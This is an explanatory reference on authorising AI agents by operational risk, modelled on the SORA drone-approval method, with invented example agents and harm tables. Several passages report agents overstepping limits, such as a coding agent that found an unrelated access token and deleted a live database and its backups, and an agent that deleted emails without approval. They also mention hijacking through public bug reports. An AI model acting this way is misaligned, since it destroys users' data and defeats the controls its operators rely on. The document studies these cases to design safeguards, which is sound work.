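# Authorizing AI Agents by Operational Risk, on the Model of Drone Approvals

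## How drone operations are approved, and why the method might suit AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools or machines, without a person approving every step. A company may give one access to its code, its customer records or its payment system, and a single underlying model may do all of these jobs for different companies. A regulator deciding whether to permit an agent could examine the model's training, abilities and test scores, or could examine the job, meaning what the operator lets the agent do and where. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it.

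Aviation regulators faced a similar choice with drones, and for a broad range of medium-risk flights they chose to base approval on the job. The operator describes the flight, rates the danger to people on the ground and to nearby aircraft, and supplies evidence of safety. The higher the danger, the stronger the evidence must be. Regulators call this method Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA).

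Three invented agents, which could all run on the same model, will serve as test cases for applying the method to AI. Agent A writes code in a copy of a system, and its company can delete and rebuild that copy at will. Agent B maintains a company's live database and reads bug reports that any member of the public can submit. Agent C handles small refund requests from strangers.

### Three categories of flight

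European law sorts drone flights into three categories, and the same drone can fall into different categories on different flights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) reserves the "open" category for the lowest-risk flights. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg at take-off and stay within 120 metres of the ground. With narrow exceptions, the pilot must keep it in sight, keep it at a safe distance from people and never fly it over a crowd. It may not carry dangerous goods or drop anything. An operator who meets these conditions needs no prior permission.

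A flight that breaks any one of these conditions normally falls into the "specific" category. The operator must then assess the risks, propose precautions and get authorisation from the competent authority, the public body that grants or refuses permission. A declaration is enough for some common types of flight. Examples of specific-category operations in the *Specific Category overview*, a guide by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), include flying beyond the pilot's sight, dropping items and operating swarms.

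The "certified" category covers drones that carry people, large drones flown over crowds, and drones carrying cargo that could seriously endanger bystanders in an accident. Its rules are the closest to those for ordinary aircraft. The drone and the operator both need certificates and, where applicable, the pilot needs a licence. An authority can also move a flight into this category if it thinks lighter requirements would not reduce the risk enough.

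In the middle category, the authorisation covers a described operation and specifies its locations, limits and precautions. The authority must grant it if the precautions are adequate for the risks, and must give reasons if it refuses. In the regulation's recitals, the European Commission wanted requirements to follow the level of risk, the characteristics of the drone and those of the area below it. So the European approach considers both the drone and the operation, and the operation determines how closely the drone is examined.

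### Where the method came from

The regulation requires a risk assessment, which is usually done with SORA. SORA was written by JARUS, the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, a group of experts from national aviation authorities and regional safety bodies that can only make recommendations. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM) Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA)* (2022), a review by a panel of the UN's civil aviation agency, explains why the group thought a new method was necessary. The rules for crewed aircraft were too burdensome for drones and suited them poorly, the technology was developing faster than regulation, and existing drone rules differed from country to country.

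The method took eight years to develop, according to the edition history in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). A first draft went to members in April 2016, public editions followed in 2017 and 2019, and the current edition, 2.5, came out in May 2024. The contributors include officials from the American, Chinese, Brazilian and South African authorities and staff of companies that make or fly drones, such as Wing, Zipline, DJI and Amazon Prime Air. A body writing the equivalent for AI agents could probably find a similar mix of people, but it is much less likely to have eight years to do it.

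The European Union adopted an earlier edition in 2019 as an "acceptable means of compliance", meaning one way, but not the only way, to satisfy the law. After nearly four years of use, both operators and national authorities wanted ambiguities resolved and some procedures simplified, according to the *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, reports in *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology* (2026) that EASA published its own version of edition 2.5 on 29 September 2025, with immediate effect.

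In the European version, EASA removed the detailed cybersecurity requirements that JARUS had written because it judged them out of proportion to the risk, though it still recommends a check for vulnerabilities, especially for riskier flights. Removing the requirements may be reasonable for a drone photographing roofs, but it would be a strange choice for Agent B, which reads whatever the public sends it.

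Britain replaced its older Operating Safety Case with UK SORA, an adapted version of SORA, on 23 April 2025. Its regulator, the CAA, has since revised UK SORA in its *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (2026). Australia's regulator, CASA, has required its own adaptation of SORA since 11 May 2026 for flights beyond the pilot's sight and other complex operations.

### One flight through the ten steps

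The European version of the method, in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), has ten steps. The operator describes the operation (step 1), grades the danger to people on the ground if it loses control of the drone (step 2), and may lower that grade by taking precautions (step 3). The operator then grades how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft (step 4), may lower that grade too (step 5), and plans how to avoid the aircraft the drone may still meet (step 6). Step 7 combines the two grades into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, which runs from I to VI and sets how much the operator must demonstrate. The last three steps determine how reliably the drone must stay inside its limits, how strictly the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives, and what evidence the operator must file with the authority.

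Suppose a surveyor wants to photograph suburban roofs from 150 metres up, above the open category's ceiling. The drone is less than a metre across and cannot fly faster than 25 metres per second. Fewer than 5,000 people live on each square kilometre below, in the kind of area EASA describes as single-family homes on small lots, apartment complexes and commercial buildings. The flight's ground risk class, SORA's grade for the danger to people on the ground, is 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. The surveyor must base the grade on the most densely populated patch under the flight path and its safety margin, so a denser corner at the edge of the area can raise the grade for the whole flight.

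Most people in a suburb are indoors at any given moment, and a drone this small shouldn't come through a roof. The surveyor can therefore claim "sheltering" as a mitigation, a precaution that lowers a risk grade. SORA rates the strength of each safeguard, which it calls robustness, as low, medium or high. Low-robustness sheltering takes one point off, which leaves class 4. In most cases, a one-point reduction represents about a 90% cut in the number of people at risk. At this level, the surveyor declares that the conditions for sheltering are met, and the authority may ask to see the evidence.

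The air risk class runs from a, where the drone is very unlikely to meet a crewed aircraft, to d. Under the CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, uncontrolled airspace in Britain generally starts at c, because light aircraft can fly there unannounced and may fly low. Keeping the drone in sight lowers the class by one, to b. A ground risk class of 4 combined with an air risk class of b gives SAIL III.

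The same drone can get a different grade in a different place. If the surveyor flies it over a denser city, with up to 50,000 people per square kilometre, the ground class starts at 6, sheltering lowers it to 5, and the flight becomes SAIL IV. The surveyor then needs a drone whose design EASA has verified, whereas at SAIL III the authority could accept the designer's own statement. If the surveyor flies it over ground that they have closed to everyone outside the operation, the class is 1 and the flight drops to SAIL II. A bigger or faster drone would also raise the grade.

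### The attraction for agents

Agents A and B show why this is appealing. If Agent A deletes every file it can reach, its company rebuilds the copy and loses about an hour. If Agent B does the same, the company may lose its customer records. A test of the shared model would give both agents the same score, and a permission based on that score would either burden Agent A with unnecessary safeguards or let Agent B run with too few. EASA similarly says that a drone flight over a large city near an airport calls for more evidence than a flight by the same aircraft below 30 metres at a protected test range.

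A second benefit, which may matter more in practice, is that an operator who can't produce the evidence required at one level can shrink the operation until a lower level applies. SORA expressly offers this option when the evidence falls short. Agent B's company could let the agent propose changes to the database without carrying them out. Agent C's company could lower the largest refund the agent may pay. A regime that licensed models would give neither company much reason to limit its agent in this way.

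The comparison between drones and AI agents has limits. ICAO states that SORA is meant only for uncrewed aircraft, and that it would need significant changes even for other new kinds of aviation. Software is less like drones than any of those are. ICAO does accept that the underlying theory could apply elsewhere, so its warning is mainly a reason not to copy the tables and numbers.

A harder objection is that a capable agent might look for ways around its limits or be persuaded to break them. A drone that loses its radio link may crash or fly away, but it can't fail in these ways. If an agent can, limits that would hold a weak model may fail to hold a strong one in the same job, and an approver would have to examine the model much more closely than a drone authority examines a small quadcopter. The drone method already requires more evidence about the design as the stakes rise, but it is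 less clear whether it can require enough for a capable agent.

### What a transfer would require

Drone regulators can already define a boundary, grade harm and measure failure, and they have an approver able to check the claims. A regulator of AI agents would have to work for these advantages.

The boundary of a drone flight is a volume of air that the operator can draw on a map. A drone that leaves it is in what SORA calls loss of control, a state that planned contingency procedures cannot handle. (The term does not refer to an AI takeover.) Agent A's disposable copy is a similar boundary, provided the copy has no route to anything else. Agent B is harder to contain. Its company can restrict which tables it may change, but that restriction does not stop strangers' text from reaching it through bug reports.

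Harm is easier to measure for drones than for AI agents. SORA counts only the deaths of people not involved in the operation. EASA explains that a death is well defined, that authorities almost never miss one, and that deaths convert easily into a rate per flight hour. The method leaves out privacy, security and damage to critical infrastructure, the last partly because countries differ in how seriously they take it. An AI agent might wipe a database, leak an address list or issue ten thousand wrong refunds, and SORA counts none of these harms. Someone would have to build a scale to rank them, and people will dispute that scale far more than they dispute whether a death counts.

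SORA also limits how often an operation may lose control, working back from a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For SAIL III, EASA puts the limit at one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours from technical causes. It assumes that these causes account for a tenth of the total, which implies roughly one loss per 1,000 hours from all causes. An agent has no obvious equivalent of a flight hour, but its operator could count failures per task, and Agent C might handle enough refunds in a month to give a reasonable sample. However, a failure rate measured on ordinary customers is a poor predictor of how often the agent would fail if one of them found wording that always gets a refund and posted it online.

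Finally, under SORA the operator's declaration is enough for modest claims, but the authority, or a body it designates, must verify the strongest ones. This works because aviation authorities already employ people who can read a failure analysis, and because the drone they approved is still the same drone a month later. One of the 17 objectives requires the operator to check periodically that the aircraft matches its authorised configuration. The company running Agent C may be unable to make that check. If it rents its model from a supplier, the supplier could replace the model overnight, and the company might first notice through a change in who gets refunds.

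## Setting the boundaries of a permitted operation

A drone operator begins its application by describing the flight, mainly as a set of nested boundaries. When the drone crosses a boundary, the crew has a procedure to follow.

### How SORA draws a flight

In normal operation the drone stays inside the flight geography. The operator can draw this as a corridor along a route, as one large block of air for many similar flights or as several separate blocks, and it must include any point where the drone will stop and hover. The contingency volume surrounds the flight geography. If the drone enters it, the crew must bring the drone back or land it safely. Together the two make up the operational volume. On the ground around them lies the ground risk buffer, the strip where a drone should come down if it escapes the operational volume. (SORA has separate requirements for a "flyaway", which carries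 on past the buffer.)

The operator has to justify these sizes. EASA ties the size of the contingency volume to the procedure for recovering the drone. Suppose the surveyor photographing suburban roofs needs four seconds to notice a problem and halt the drone. At its top speed of 25 metres per second, the drone covers 100 metres in that time, so a contingency volume 20 metres wide would be too narrow. Traficom gives a minimum ratio of 1:1 for the buffer, so a drone flying at a height of 150 metres needs a buffer at least 150 metres wide. Wide margins may take in a denser neighbourhood and raise the ground risk class.

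Britain's Civil Aviation Authority asks applicants to define the operational volume as a circle or polygon in latitude and longitude, with its vertical extent, so two officials with the same application would draw the same boundary.

The crew follows standard procedures while the operation is normal. In an abnormal situation, the flight can't continue under those procedures, but nobody is in immediate danger. EASA's examples include reduced engine performance and the failure of a system that has a working backup. The crew then uses contingency procedures, which should either restore normal operation or end the flight safely. Under SORA, the operation is still "in control" at this stage.

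If those procedures fail, the operation is in loss of control. JARUS also uses that term for any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence". The crew then carries out emergency procedures, such as triggering a system that ends the flight. It should start them as soon as the drone reaches the outer edge of the operational volume, and may start them earlier if, for example, the drone has lost propulsion. A separate emergency response plan covers the aftermath, such as getting the emergency services to a crash.

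The drone's position alone doesn't determine the state of the operation. An engine can falter inside the flight geography, and a crash there is a loss of control even though the drone never crossed the boundary. An unplanned emergency termination is also a loss of control, so an operator can't avoid having one on its record by ending a troubled flight early.

### An operating envelope for Agent B

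An operating envelope limits where and when an operation may run, what it may access and do, and under what conditions. For software, most of those limits concern access and action. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts an agent's possible actions into three tiers: those it may take alone, those it may propose but not take until a person approves, and those it may never take. In the paper's hospital example, a group of agents may read a patient's chart and draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but may never sign the discharge order.

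A similar division works for Agent B, the database maintainer. The limits below are invented for illustration.

| | Agent B may act alone | Agent B must pause and ask | Hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Live database, bug tracker | A fault seems to lie in another system | Any connection to the backup store or payment system |
| Credentials | One key, which opens four named tables | The database refuses the key twice in an hour | Use of any other key |
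| Actions | Read rows, correct up to 100 rows per job | Correct 101 to 1,000 rows, or change a table's structure | Correct more than 1,000 rows, or delete a table |
| Spending | Up to €20 of computing a day | €20 to €40 | Above €40 |
| Duration | 9:00 to 17:00, with an engineer on duty | A third failed attempt at the same repair | The key expires at 17:00 |
| Data | Order and stock records | A repair requires a customer's address | Customer data leaves the company's network |

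Some pauses in the middle column are routine. Changing a table's structure may be part of the job, so pausing to ask first is not a malfunction. Two refusals of the key in an hour are more worrying, because they suggest that the agent is attempting something outside its job. SORA, by contrast, treats every entry into the contingency volume as abnormal. Agent B's company would need to log routine requests separately from warning signs, or it could learn little from its records about how often things go wrong.

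Designers can easily forget the limit on repeated attempts. Arora and colleagues treat "keep trying" as a decision designers must make explicitly, and name missing stop conditions as a common cause of runaway behaviour.

SORA's reasoning about size also applies to agents, but an agent can do its damage before anyone reacts. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in late April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. Emailing an engineer when Agent B reaches row 101 would therefore be a poor safeguard. The database itself has to check the count before each change and hold the job at the limit.

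At the hard stop, the database refuses the action and the company's systems suspend the key. Stopping halfway through a change can leave records inconsistent, so the database should also undo the unfinished job. The nearest equivalent of a ground risk buffer is a period in which damage can still be reversed. For example, the company could keep deleted rows for a week in a store that Agent B's key can't open. The PocketOS agent could reach the backups as well as the data, so PocketOS had little protection against a mistake.

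### Capability and permission

The envelope describes what Agent B is permitted to do, which can be much less than what it is capable of doing. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) builds a method for companies around this distinction. Its central document, the Agent Operating Envelope, sets out permitted and prohibited actions, required approvals, and the accounts, data and tools within scope. It also limits duration and resources, and specifies when the agent must hand over to a person and when it loses its permission. Most of this appears in Agent B's table. A useful addition is a list of counterparties, the outside people and organisations the agent may deal with, which would matter a good deal for Agent C's refunds.

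A separate scale, from 0 to 4, rates how independently an agent may act within the envelope. An agent at level 0 only retrieves and presents information, while one at level 4 coordinates broad tasks under supervision. At level 2, a person must approve every consequential external action. At level 3, the agent may take a defined class of these actions without approval for each one.

Cuneo and colleagues say that a risk score does not mechanically set this level. Deployment requires technical evidence that the controls work, permission under law and company policy, and someone accountable who accepts the remaining risk, and none of these establishes the others. For example, a low risk score can't make up for missing legal permission. SORA is more mechanical because its two risk grades determine the SAIL, but the SAIL doesn't govern how freely the drone may act.

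Room for judgement is probably an advantage for a company deciding about its own agent. It is more of a concern for a public authority, because two officials could read the same application and grant different levels of independence.

In the worked example, a fictional banking group wants an assistant to explain accounts, review bills and arrange payments. The client would approve each payment, which puts the proposal at level 2. Each approval covers an exact account, payee, amount, currency and date, and the bank's payment service checks all of them before any money moves. If the payee changes after approval, the service rejects the payment. The agent holds no credential that would let it bypass this check.

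Even so, the bank does not authorise the assistant and permits only engineering and testing. The bank's existing payment services are adequate, but nobody has tested them with the agent attached, and the agent's own evaluations do not yet exist. A new source of bills would also stay outside the envelope until the bank had checked it.

The example shows little more than how the paperwork would fit together. Cuneo and colleagues state that their method "has not been empirically validated", and they propose comparing it with companies' existing practice on matched cases. Nobody yet knows whether it leads to better decisions or whether different assessors would agree.

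*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems in use at ExxonMobil and grades each on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what it may do. A system's capability limits how much it may be permitted to do, but its permissions can be set below that limit.

One of the two systems is close to Agent B. It finds and repairs gaps in a database of drilling measurements, and it is capable of level 4, pursuing that goal through many steps without supervision. The company holds it at level 3, where a person approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt dependent data. The company could later drop the system to level 2, where it would only recommend repairs, without reassessing its abilities. The company is describing its own systems and gives no accident rates, so these examples are better evidence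 that the separation is workable than that it prevents harm.

### Finding an agent's position

A drone's position is also uncertain. Traficom tells operators to allow for the accuracy of the navigation system, the drone's deviation from its path, map errors and system delays. But the operator can express each of these as a distance or a time and widen the volume to match.

No instrument measures an agent's position, so the company has to infer it from the credentials the agent can reach, the systems that accept them and the changes that could follow. PocketOS got this badly wrong. The AI Incident Database records that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume. The company had created the token to manage web domains, but the hosting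 provider gave every token of that type blanket permissions. The agent was nominally in the test environment, but with that token within reach it could already delete the live database.

An agent can also misjudge where it is operating. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one, and that backups recovered only part of the data.

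General-purpose tools make the inference even harder. If Agent B can use only a tool that corrects one row in one table, the company knows what the agent can reach. But a command line accepts almost any instruction that the computer can carry out, and a browser can open almost any site and use whatever accounts are logged in. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs a command line to run tests, but can also use it to reach any credentials stored in its environment and internal services on the network. This access can lead to harm even if nothing malfunctions.

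Computer security usually relies on least privilege, giving a program only the access its task requires. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), detailed access rules work for tools with well-defined functions but do not suit agents that operate a whole computer, browser or phone. Even where such rules would work, current products can have coarse permissions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of IronClaw, an agent system with just four permissions for its sandboxed tools.

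The access a task needs is also hard to predict. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one code repository. But a general-purpose agent takes on many different tasks, so an estimate of the access it needs can be too narrow or too broad. Agents often pick a more powerful tool than the task requires.

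A general tool is much less risky in a closed environment. Agent A can have an unrestricted command line in its sealed, disposable copy because the edge of the copy is the boundary, and the company need not predict every command. Agent B has to work on the live database, so its company would need another solution. It could replace the command line with a few narrow commands, such as "correct this row", and accept that some repairs will need an engineer. An applicant that insists on a general tool in a live system should have to list everything the tool can reach, and the authority should treat that list as the real envelope.

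### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A drone stays within its flight geography if every point on its path lies inside it. But an agent can take only permitted actions and still produce a result that its boundaries were meant to prevent. Suppose a customer reports that an order has vanished. Agent B has approval to read the customer's address and to post replies in the public bug tracker. It repairs the record and posts a reply quoting the corrected entry in full, which makes the customer's address public.

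Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that ordinary access control cannot catch this kind of failure because it blocks categories of action regardless of what the agent did before. An agent allowed to read a database and send email can therefore leak the data. Human approval only partly solves the problem, because the reviewer may see only a harmless final step and may have too many requests to examine any closely.

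They propose that, before every step, a separate program calculate the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation. A simple rule of this kind for Agent B would be that once the agent had read a customer's address, it could not post public replies for the rest of the job. This rule would have prevented the leak, but it would also block a harmless "thanks, fixed", and someone would have had to foresee the risk of reading an address and then replying publicly.

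Kaptein and colleagues offer a formal framework but no experimental results. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on agent permissions and named two main unsolved problems, limiting combined actions and enforcing permissions while an agent is running. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that permissions held by several agents can combine in the same way, even if no single agent holds a dangerous pair.

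### Limits that a machine can enforce

Still, many limits on an agent are exact. Agent B's key opens only four tables, the payment system can decline a charge that would take the day's spending above €40, and the key stops working at 17:00. In one respect these boundaries are better than a drone's, because wind can push a drone across a line, while a database rejects a request made with the wrong key.

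This also partly answers the worry that a capable agent will find ways around its limits. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a company can work out the permissions for each job when it assigns the work, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). An agent cannot misuse a credential that doesn't exist in its system, however good it is at reasoning or evasion, so the protection should hold as agents improve. Keeping credentials out of an agent's system is hard, however. In the PocketOS case, the company had not given the agent the token for use in its task, but had left it in a file that the agent could read.

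Written instructions are much weaker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest emails to delete but do nothing until she approved. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was far larger, and the instruction apparently dropped out of the model's working memory as it processed the mail. The agent began deleting emails, and Yue had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts the episode and describes an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded their users' authorization in 19.2% of test runs.

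Some limits, however, can only be written as instructions. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a test for identifying them. A rule suits automatic enforcement if a machine can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear-cut, and applying it takes little social or ethical judgement. For an agent that buys supplies, a rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 rates "high" for suitability, while a rule that the agent must rank suppliers fairly rates "low". Koch has not tried the test on a working system, but the distinction seems sound.

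Most of Agent B's table passes: the systems, the key, the row counts, the spending cap and the hours. The rule about public replies passes only if a program tracks what the agent has read. "Treat bug reports as information, never as orders" is harder, because a legitimate report may well ask for a repair, and no precise rule separates a request the agent should act on from an attempt to hijack it.

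A machine cannot enforce the rule "Do not mislead customers." Suppose Agent B tells a customer that a fault is fixed. Whether this misleads depends on whether the repair worked, what the customer takes "fixed" to mean and what the reply leaves out. The company could restrict Agent B to three standard replies and let it send "fixed" only after an automatic test has passed. A machine can enforce that, and it would prevent many false statements. But a customer whose order the fault had erased might still think "fixed" meant the order had been restored. Koch warns about reducing a broad duty to an easily checked rule in this way.

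Better notation may make more limits enforceable. Arora and colleagues think current tools can encode lists of permitted tools, time limits on stored memory and triggers for human approval. They think an agent's purpose and its duty to record where information came from need richer languages, which nobody has yet developed.

For now, an authority could require Agent B's company to name the system that enforces each limit in the envelope. If the company can point only to a sentence in the agent's instructions, the authority should assume that the agent can cross that limit, and include what it could do beyond the limit when grading the possible harm.

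## Grading the harm if control is lost

After drawing the boundaries of a flight, a drone operator works out how many people the drone could kill if the crew lost control. SORA expresses this as a ground risk class, which the operator reads from a table before claiming any credit for precautions.

### The ground risk table

In EASA's version of the table, each column covers drones up to a certain size and speed, and each row covers a band of population density.

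| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s | Up to 20 m and 120 m/s | Up to 40 m and 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground closed to outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

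Size means the wingspan of a fixed-wing drone or the greatest distance between blade tips on a drone with several rotors. A drone has to meet both limits of its column, so a 1-metre drone that can reach 30 metres per second belongs with the 3-metre drones. Speed means the highest speed the crew could command, even if they plan to fly slowly, because a drone out of control may fly faster than planned.

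In the original JARUS version, a drone that weighs 250 grams or less and flies no faster than 25 metres per second is in class 1 wherever it flies. EASA does not apply this exemption over crowds.

If the class is still above 7 after all precautions, SORA does not cover the flight. The operator can change the operation or turn to the certified category.

The table helps keep flights within SORA's target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. This is a target level of safety, meaning the highest rate of harm that the method accepts. JARUS chose the figure so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do, a level it regards as socially acceptable. The target is the same for every class. Because losing control over a city centre is more likely to kill someone than losing control over farmland, a crew flying over a city centre must lose control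 far less often to meet it.

### The arithmetic behind the classes

The classes rest on a short formula:

deaths per flight hour = losses of control per flight hour × people per square metre × critical area

The critical area is the patch of ground where a crash would probably kill a standing person. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) puts it at 6.5, 65, 650, 6,500 and 65,000 square metres for the five columns of the table. The smallest is about half a parking space and the largest about nine football pitches.

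The surveyor's 1-metre drone flies over a suburb, where the top of the density band is 5,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.005 per square metre. Multiplying by 6.5 square metres gives 0.0325 deaths per loss of control, or one death in about 31 crashes. To meet the target without any precautions, the surveyor could lose control at most once in about 32,500 hours.

Moving one column to the right multiplies the critical area by ten, and moving one row down multiplies the number of people by ten. Either move adds one to the class. A 3-metre drone over ground with 500 people per square kilometre has ten times the surveyor's critical area and a tenth of the people, so it has the same expected deaths and the same class, 5. In mathematical terms, the class is a logarithm, and this formula reproduces every entry in the five middle rows:

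class ≈ 6.5 + log₁₀(people per square metre × critical area in square metres)

EASA's guidelines also explain how to calculate a critical area. In the standard model, the drone glides into the ground at 35 degrees, so it could hit a person about 1.8 metres tall anywhere along the last 2.6 metres of ground it crosses. This danger strip is as wide as the drone plus a person, or 1.6 metres for a 1-metre drone, and covers 4.1 square metres. A half-circle at the end brings the total to 5.1 square metres, so the table's figure of 6.5 includes a small safety margin.

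For bigger drones, the model adds the distance the wreck slides before it is too slow to kill. For drones between 1 and 8 metres, it then reduces the result by 40%, because trees, walls and other obstacles stop some of the wreckage. An operator who thinks the table is too harsh can do this calculation for its own drone. In EASA's example, a drone 3.4 metres across belongs in the 8-metre column by size, but its calculated critical area is only 62 square metres, so the operator may use the 3-metre column, which lowers the class by one.

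The whole formula gives a slightly awkward result for the surveyor's flight, which comes out at more than three times the target death rate. Sheltering protects about nine people in ten, which cuts the expected deaths to 0.00325 per loss of control. The flight is SAIL III, which allows roughly one loss of control per 1,000 hours, so the expected rate is 3.25 deaths per million hours.

The same gap appears lower down the scale. A SAIL II operation should lose control less than once in a hundred flight hours, according to *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a paper from Estonia's transport authority, Transpordiamet. Flying a 1-metre drone over ground with 50 people per square kilometre is in class 3, which makes it a SAIL II operation where air traffic is light. Its total is also 3.25.

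Part of the gap is deliberate. CasEx, a software package that implements the mathematics of Annex F, JARUS's paper on the theory of ground risk, subtracts 0.3 from every class by default to compensate for cautious assumptions elsewhere in the model. On a logarithmic scale, 0.3 is a factor of two. My calculation also used the highest population density in the band. At about 1,600 people per square kilometre, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, the surveyor's flight would cause almost exactly one death per million hours. The classes seem accurate to within a factor of about three, which is respectable for a table that takes an operator only a minute to read.

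### Objections and revisions

When EASA published a draft of the guidelines, America's Federal Aviation Administration objected that the crash model assumes a complete loss of power, which is unlikely to be the worst case for a drone with several rotors. A drone that loses only some of its rotors may keep using the others to stay level and hit the ground under power, with much more energy. EASA replied that crash tests would also require assumptions, about speeds, heights and the hardness of the ground, and that some simplification was unavoidable. A Swiss industry association pointed out that the critical area jumps between a drone of 1.00 metres and one of 1.01 metres because the model ignores sliding for the smaller one, but EASA kept the jump.

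Shelley (2023), in *Ground Risk Model for UAVs*, makes a more basic objection to the scale, which is that SORA's ground risk keeps rising after the probability of a death has stopped rising. Critical area partly justifies this, because a larger drone sweeps more ground and may hit more people. But it doesn't justify the rise over ground closed to outsiders, where the class climbs from 1 to 3 even though the formula gives zero deaths for a drone of any size if nobody is there. The code in CasEx treats closed ground as having up to 0.25 people per square kilometre, which seems a fair allowance for the occasional trespasser.

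JARUS has also revised the grades. Edition 2.0 described population density in words and took account of a drone's kinetic energy, while edition 2.5 uses numerical density bands and maximum speed. In *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models* (2025), del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov compare the two editions cell by cell and find that classes tend to be higher in the new edition, though some are lower.

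| Flight | Class in 2.0 | Class in 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m drone, in sight, under 5,000 people per km² | 4 | 5 |
| 1 m drone, in sight, under 50,000 | 4 | 6 |
| 40 m drone, in sight, under 500 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 m drone, beyond sight, under 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 m drone, beyond sight, under 5,000 | 10 | 8 |

Some of the increase occurs because edition 2.0 gave a lower starting class to drones that the pilot could see, while edition 2.5 applies that credit at a later step. But operators can still end up with heavier requirements. In an example set in Madrid's Retiro park, a small drone with several rotors goes from SAIL II to SAIL IV, even after credit for sheltering. If the drone weighed under 250 grams, it would stay at SAIL II.

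All three authors worked for drone companies and sat on the JARUS task force that wrote the new edition. Their request for a transitional period of a few years is partly on behalf of their own industry, but anyone can repeat their comparison of the tables. The 40-metre drone rose three classes between editions, which nominally means a thousandfold increase in danger, although the drone itself had not become any more dangerous.

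The population figures also cause problems. EASA warns that maps based on census data may show shopping streets and industrial estates as empty, although they fill up during the day. For flights up to about 150 metres high, it suggests a map with squares 200 metres across. Del Estal Herrero and his co-authors think the method's squares are poorly suited to very low flights, such as those for inspecting structures or spraying crops. In Britain, the CAA's *Determining Population Density* (2026) warns applicants that an inaccurate figure may delay an application or lead to disproportionate precautions. But these disputes are about facts, so a better map or a site visit can settle many of them.

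### A harm class for agents

An agent has no critical area, and no map shows how much damage it could do. The harm class below is an illustration built for this reference. It equals a score for reach (how far the damage could spread) plus a score for reversibility (how hard the damage would be to undo), minus 1.

| Reach | Undone at once (1) | Undone at a cost (2) | Permanent (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
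| 1. A disposable test system | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2. One person's accounts | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. One team | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4. One organisation | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5. Many organisations or customers | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 6. Essential services or lives | 6 | 7 | 8, outside the scheme |

An operator would grade the worst credible outcome, given everything the agent can reach. The operator's intentions don't lower the grade, just as a drone is graded on its top speed even if the operator plans to fly slowly. Both scores must describe the same outcome, and if several bad outcomes are possible, the highest class counts. Backups and other safeguards don't lower the grade at this stage.

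Agent A scores 1 for reach and 1 for reversibility, so it is in class 1. It works in a disposable copy, and anything of value there also exists elsewhere. This is like flying a drone over closed ground. The classification holds only if the copy is sealed.

Agent C pays small refunds to strangers. A wrong refund affects one customer's account (2), and the company can correct it at some cost (2), so the harm is class 3. That grade assumes the payment system would stop a run of bad refunds early. If a customer found wording that always got a refund and the agent paid out ten thousand times, the loss would fall on the whole company, and the class would be 5. The company would therefore need a cap on total payments as well as on each refund.

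Agent B maintains a live database. If it destroyed the order records, one organisation (4) could suffer a permanent loss (3), which gives class 6. An assessor might instead consider the customers whose orders disappeared. There are many of them (5), but the company could repair the harm at a cost (2), so the class is again 6.

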